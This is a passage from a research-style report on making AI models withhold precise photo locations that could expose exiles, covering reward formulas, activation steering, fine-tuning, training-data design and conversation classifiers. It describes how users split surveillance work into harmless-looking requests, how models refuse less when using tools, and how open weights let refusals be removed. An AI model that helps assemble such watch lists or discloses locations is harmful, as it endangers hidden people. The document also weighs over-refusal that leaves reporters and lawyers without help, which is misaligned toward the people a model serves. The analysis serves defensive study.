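An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one scores low. The next table uses invented scores to apply the formula to the case of the woman who uploads her missing brother's photo and asks where he is.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the street | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the city | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Refuses and offers nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
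| Declines, explains family tracing and offers to draft a message | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The result depends on the safety score the written policy gives to naming the city. General chemical principles without quantities are usually much safer than a full recipe, but a vague location may be all an informant or a police force needs. If the policy treated naming any city as perfectly safe, that answer would earn 0.6, and a grader who found it slightly more helpful would teach the model to prefer it to the offer of a message.

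OpenAI trained o3 to refuse and GPT-5 to give safe completions. In a test on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in other ways, OpenAI also trained two versions of a smaller model, one with each method. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests, and its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

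Some of the prompts asked for help locating people or revealing their private data. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in the wider category of sensitive information, but Yuan and colleagues don't report a separate result for locating people. In VLM-GeoPrivacy, GPT-5 gave too precise a location at least as often as o3 did. This is probably because a model learns to withhold only what the policy treats as harmful, and OpenAI's policy may not have covered ordinary photos.

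Two features of the method would need to change for requests about exiles. The graders are given only the request and the final answer, so an agent that finds an exile's address and leaves it in its search log loses no reward. They also favour refusals that give reasons, so the policy would have to rule out reasons that hint the person is in danger.

### Steering a model from inside

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues examined whether hidden states contain the proper disclosure level before the model starts writing. At level A, the model discloses nothing as precise as a country. At level B it discloses a country or city, and at level C an exact site. They split 1,198 photos from VLM-GeoPrivacy into 717 to build their method, 238 to adjust it and 243 to test it.

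They began with a probe, a formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights so that the total came close to 0 for level A, 1 for B and 2 for C. On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe picked the right level for 57.6% of the test photos, while the model's own answers were right for 47.3%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's answers don't reliably reflect the information it has about the right level. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 717 labelled photos, while the model answered without any. Always choosing A would also have been right 40% of the time. The hidden states evidently contain a useful but fairly weak signal.

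The three levels also turned out to be in order. Let m(A), m(B) and m(C) be the average hidden states for photos at each level, and let "unit" mean scaling a direction to length 1. The steps between neighbouring levels are

d₁ = unit(m(A) − m(B))

d₂ = unit(m(B) − m(C))

If both steps point the same way, their cosine similarity is 1, and if they are unrelated it is 0. In Qwen3.5-4B it reached 0.88, so the levels lie roughly along a line. The researchers combined the steps into one axis and gave each new photo a position on it:

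a = unit(d₁ + d₂)

u = (h − m) · a

Here h is the hidden state for the new photo and question, and m is the average over all the photos used to build the method. A higher u means more reason to withhold. A "router" then sets the level by comparing u with two cut-offs. For Qwen3.5-4B, the level is A if u is at least 0.371, C if u is below 0.056, and B in between. The router was correct for 65.0% of the photos.

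Choosing a level doesn't yet change the answer. For that, the researchers averaged the hidden states during answers that had actually revealed each level, r(A), r(B) and r(C), and took the differences:

v(A) = r(A) − r(B)

v(C) = r(C) − r(B)

As Qwen3.5-4B writes each word of its answer, the system can add a steering vector to one layer's hidden state. If the router chose A, the system adds 2.5 × v(A), which pushes the answer towards saying less. If the router chose C, it adds 3.5 × v(C), and if the router chose B, it adds nothing.

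The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B in percent. The last column covers only photos whose location the model should have withheld.

| Method | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Named the country or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.3 | 43.6 | 9.1 | 82.7 |
| Privacy policy in the prompt | 48.8 | 41.7 | 9.5 | 86.6 |
| The same push towards silence for every photo | 50.0 | 34.7 | 15.3 | 75.5 |
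| Router and steering | 58.5 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 54.2 |
| Router and a written instruction | 65.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| Steering with the correct level supplied | 73.9 | 25.7 | 0.4 | 38.5 |

Steering reduced over-disclosure by about 13 percentage points and made few additional answers too vague. But on this model it worked less well than having the router choose the level of precision and telling the model in words to use it. On the other three models, steering worked better than instructions, perhaps because those models follow instructions less well. If a company's model follows instructions reliably, a separate router and a plain instruction may be enough.

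Even when the researchers supplied the correct level, a quarter of the steered answers were too precise. This is partly because the system does not intervene at level B, where the model often names the exact site. That is a serious problem for someone who can safely reveal a city but not a street.

Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the router and steering vectors with photos from DoxBench, the Californian collection that includes pictures of homes. Steering raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on DoxBench from 13.9% to 37.0%, but 55% of its answers were still too precise. Most of the model's gains from steering and fine-tuning disappeared under manipulative prompts.

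*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to change how a model words its refusals. The model still refuses, but steering pushes its reply towards an explanation and a constructive alternative, which is close to what a family looking for a relative needs.

### What the trade means for exiles and reporters

The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B revealed at least the country for 81 of the 98 test photos whose location it should have withheld. The steered model did so for 52, and the fine-tuned model for 29. The fine-tuned model is therefore much less likely to expose an exile whose kitchen appears in such a photo.

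A reporter may be worse off with the fine-tuned model than with the steered one. Of the 145 photos for which the model was allowed to name at least a country, the fine-tuned model was too vague about 55 and the steered model about 26. These figures understate the reporter's difficulty, because VLM-GeoPrivacy usually counts withholding a protest's location as correct.

On the test photos, fine-tuning produces 17.5 points less over-disclosure than steering but 11.8 points more under-disclosure. Fine-tuning is therefore better unless a needlessly vague answer is about 1.5 times as bad as an overly precise one, which few people would accept when the person in the photo may be hiding.

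Ordinary use would change this calculation, because far fewer photos are sensitive. Suppose 50 photos in 1,000 should not get a precise answer, and the models make mistakes at the same rates as in the test. Fine-tuning would then prevent about 15 over-disclosures and add about 190 vague answers, or about 13 for each over-disclosure prevented. That may be worthwhile if most of the 190 users are tourists, but less so if many are asylum lawyers. A company could add fewer vague answers by using the stricter model only when a photo shows a home or a recognisable private person.

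Chen and colleagues set the right level from the photo alone, so none of these methods trains the model to be more careful when a user has just pasted in a file on the relatives of the person in the photo.

### The training data this would need

There is no published dataset for training models to use such clues in searches for exiles, so the following design is a proposal. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately.

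The training data would consist mainly of matched pairs of requests like those in a test, but with different people, towns and stories from the test's. Each language and community should appear equally often among the harmless and the dangerous requests. If every dangerous example involved Uyghurs, the model could learn to refuse anything about Uyghurs.

Trainers could adapt Franchi and colleagues' scoring method. It compared each answer with the norms of the novel it came from and with those of another novel chosen at random, and penalised answers that fitted both. Trainers could reward a model only when it answers the harmless request in a pair and declines the dangerous one, so that refusing both earns no reward.

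The example replies should include a safer route that suits the requester. For example, a reply could refer a sister to the Red Cross or Red Crescent, or help a friend write to mutual acquaintances. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on replies that contain a refusal, a reason, or both, with the aim of reducing false refusals. A similar comparison could show which form of reply teaches a model to refuse the officer without also refusing the asylum lawyer.

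Some training conversations should reveal the danger only after several messages. A user might ask about a choir's repertoire, then its concert hall, and mention only in the sixth message that the soprano has fled her country. From then on the model should give no more details about where she is, and it should neither confirm nor correct what it said earlier. An apology such as "I shouldn't have told you the town" would confirm that the town was right. The sign of danger should appear at different points in different examples, and many long conversations should contain no danger, or the model may learn to treat any long conversation as suspicious.

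GPTGeoChat shows one way to label such conversations: its annotators recorded what the model had revealed at each turn. For conversations about exiles, annotators would also have to record how much more the model could safely say. The claim that training on these labels would work is an inference. One study used 700 examples and another used 1,350 samples, which suggests that the dataset need not be enormous, but those studies covered simpler decisions, and covering a dozen languages would take more examples.

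### Why one reply is too small a unit

A model could pass every test that scores one reply at a time and still help build a watch list, because someone can split the work into separate requests to translate posts, sort them by town and format a table. A single batch of the posts that the surveillance vendor S2T gave Claude would have looked much like market research.

Models may also refuse less often when they use tools than when they only write replies. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to use a tool to send somebody private information about a third person, and separately to send a harmless professional update. Models refused the private disclosure less often when they used the tool, though the size of the drop varied by model. Training on written replies alone could therefore produce an assistant that refuses to give an address in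 a chat but will send it in an email.

A conversation-level classifier is a second model that processes the whole conversation and estimates whether the parts add up to something harmful. For example, it can detect that a user has added a column for relatives to a table of towns. If it flags the conversation, the company can stop the assistant, switch to stricter rules or have a person review the exchange. It can't detect work that a user has spread over several accounts or other companies' assistants.

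Investigators can compare accounts by their templates, timing and internet connections. Anthropic noticed that accounts in two of its three linked Chinese cases used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. Anthropic also uses what it learns from such cases in new safeguards and in training. An investigation usually comes after some of the harm is done, but it can stop a whole unit, while a refusal stops only one request.

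Dissidents suffer much of the harm from this monitoring. They write about police, arrests, relatives at home and protests abroad, the same subjects a classifier would look for. Many also use VPNs, and thousands of unrelated people can share one exit point. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to hostile users, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers would look at about 1,000 innocent accounts to find 80 hostile ones, and exiles and reporters would probably be over-represented among those innocent accounts.

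Stored conversations can also reach other people. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites a report that nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were searchable on Google. If Anthropic wrongly flagged an exile and shared its findings with authorities, even with good intentions, it could put that person's name in a police file. A company can limit the danger by having software check conversations before any person reads them, deleting the results for accounts it clears, and requiring a second review before it sends a user's identity to a government. These measures reduce the intrusion, but a company still has to examine more than one part of a project to detect that a user has split it into harmless-looking parts.

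### Open models and other languages

All of these protections are weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the router, the steering vectors and the written policy. Fine-tuned caution is part of the weights, but further training can reverse it. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration, another way to remove a model's refusals. Such defences may hinder a lone contractor, but a state with its own engineers can keep trying or choose an open model without them.

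Language is the other large gap. Chen and colleagues' published prompts are all in English. Franchi and colleagues used British, American, French and Russian novels, and they warn that some of the tests they used centre on characters from rich Western countries. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim find a linguistic bias in existing tests of photo location and offer a new test based on Korean streets. The new test measures how well models locate photos, not whether they refuse more readily in one language than another.

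No study cited here shows whether the caution a model learns in English carries over to Persian or Tigrinya. A model could also be too cautious in those languages, and a refugee who speaks only Tigrinya may have no other assistant to ask how to find her brother.
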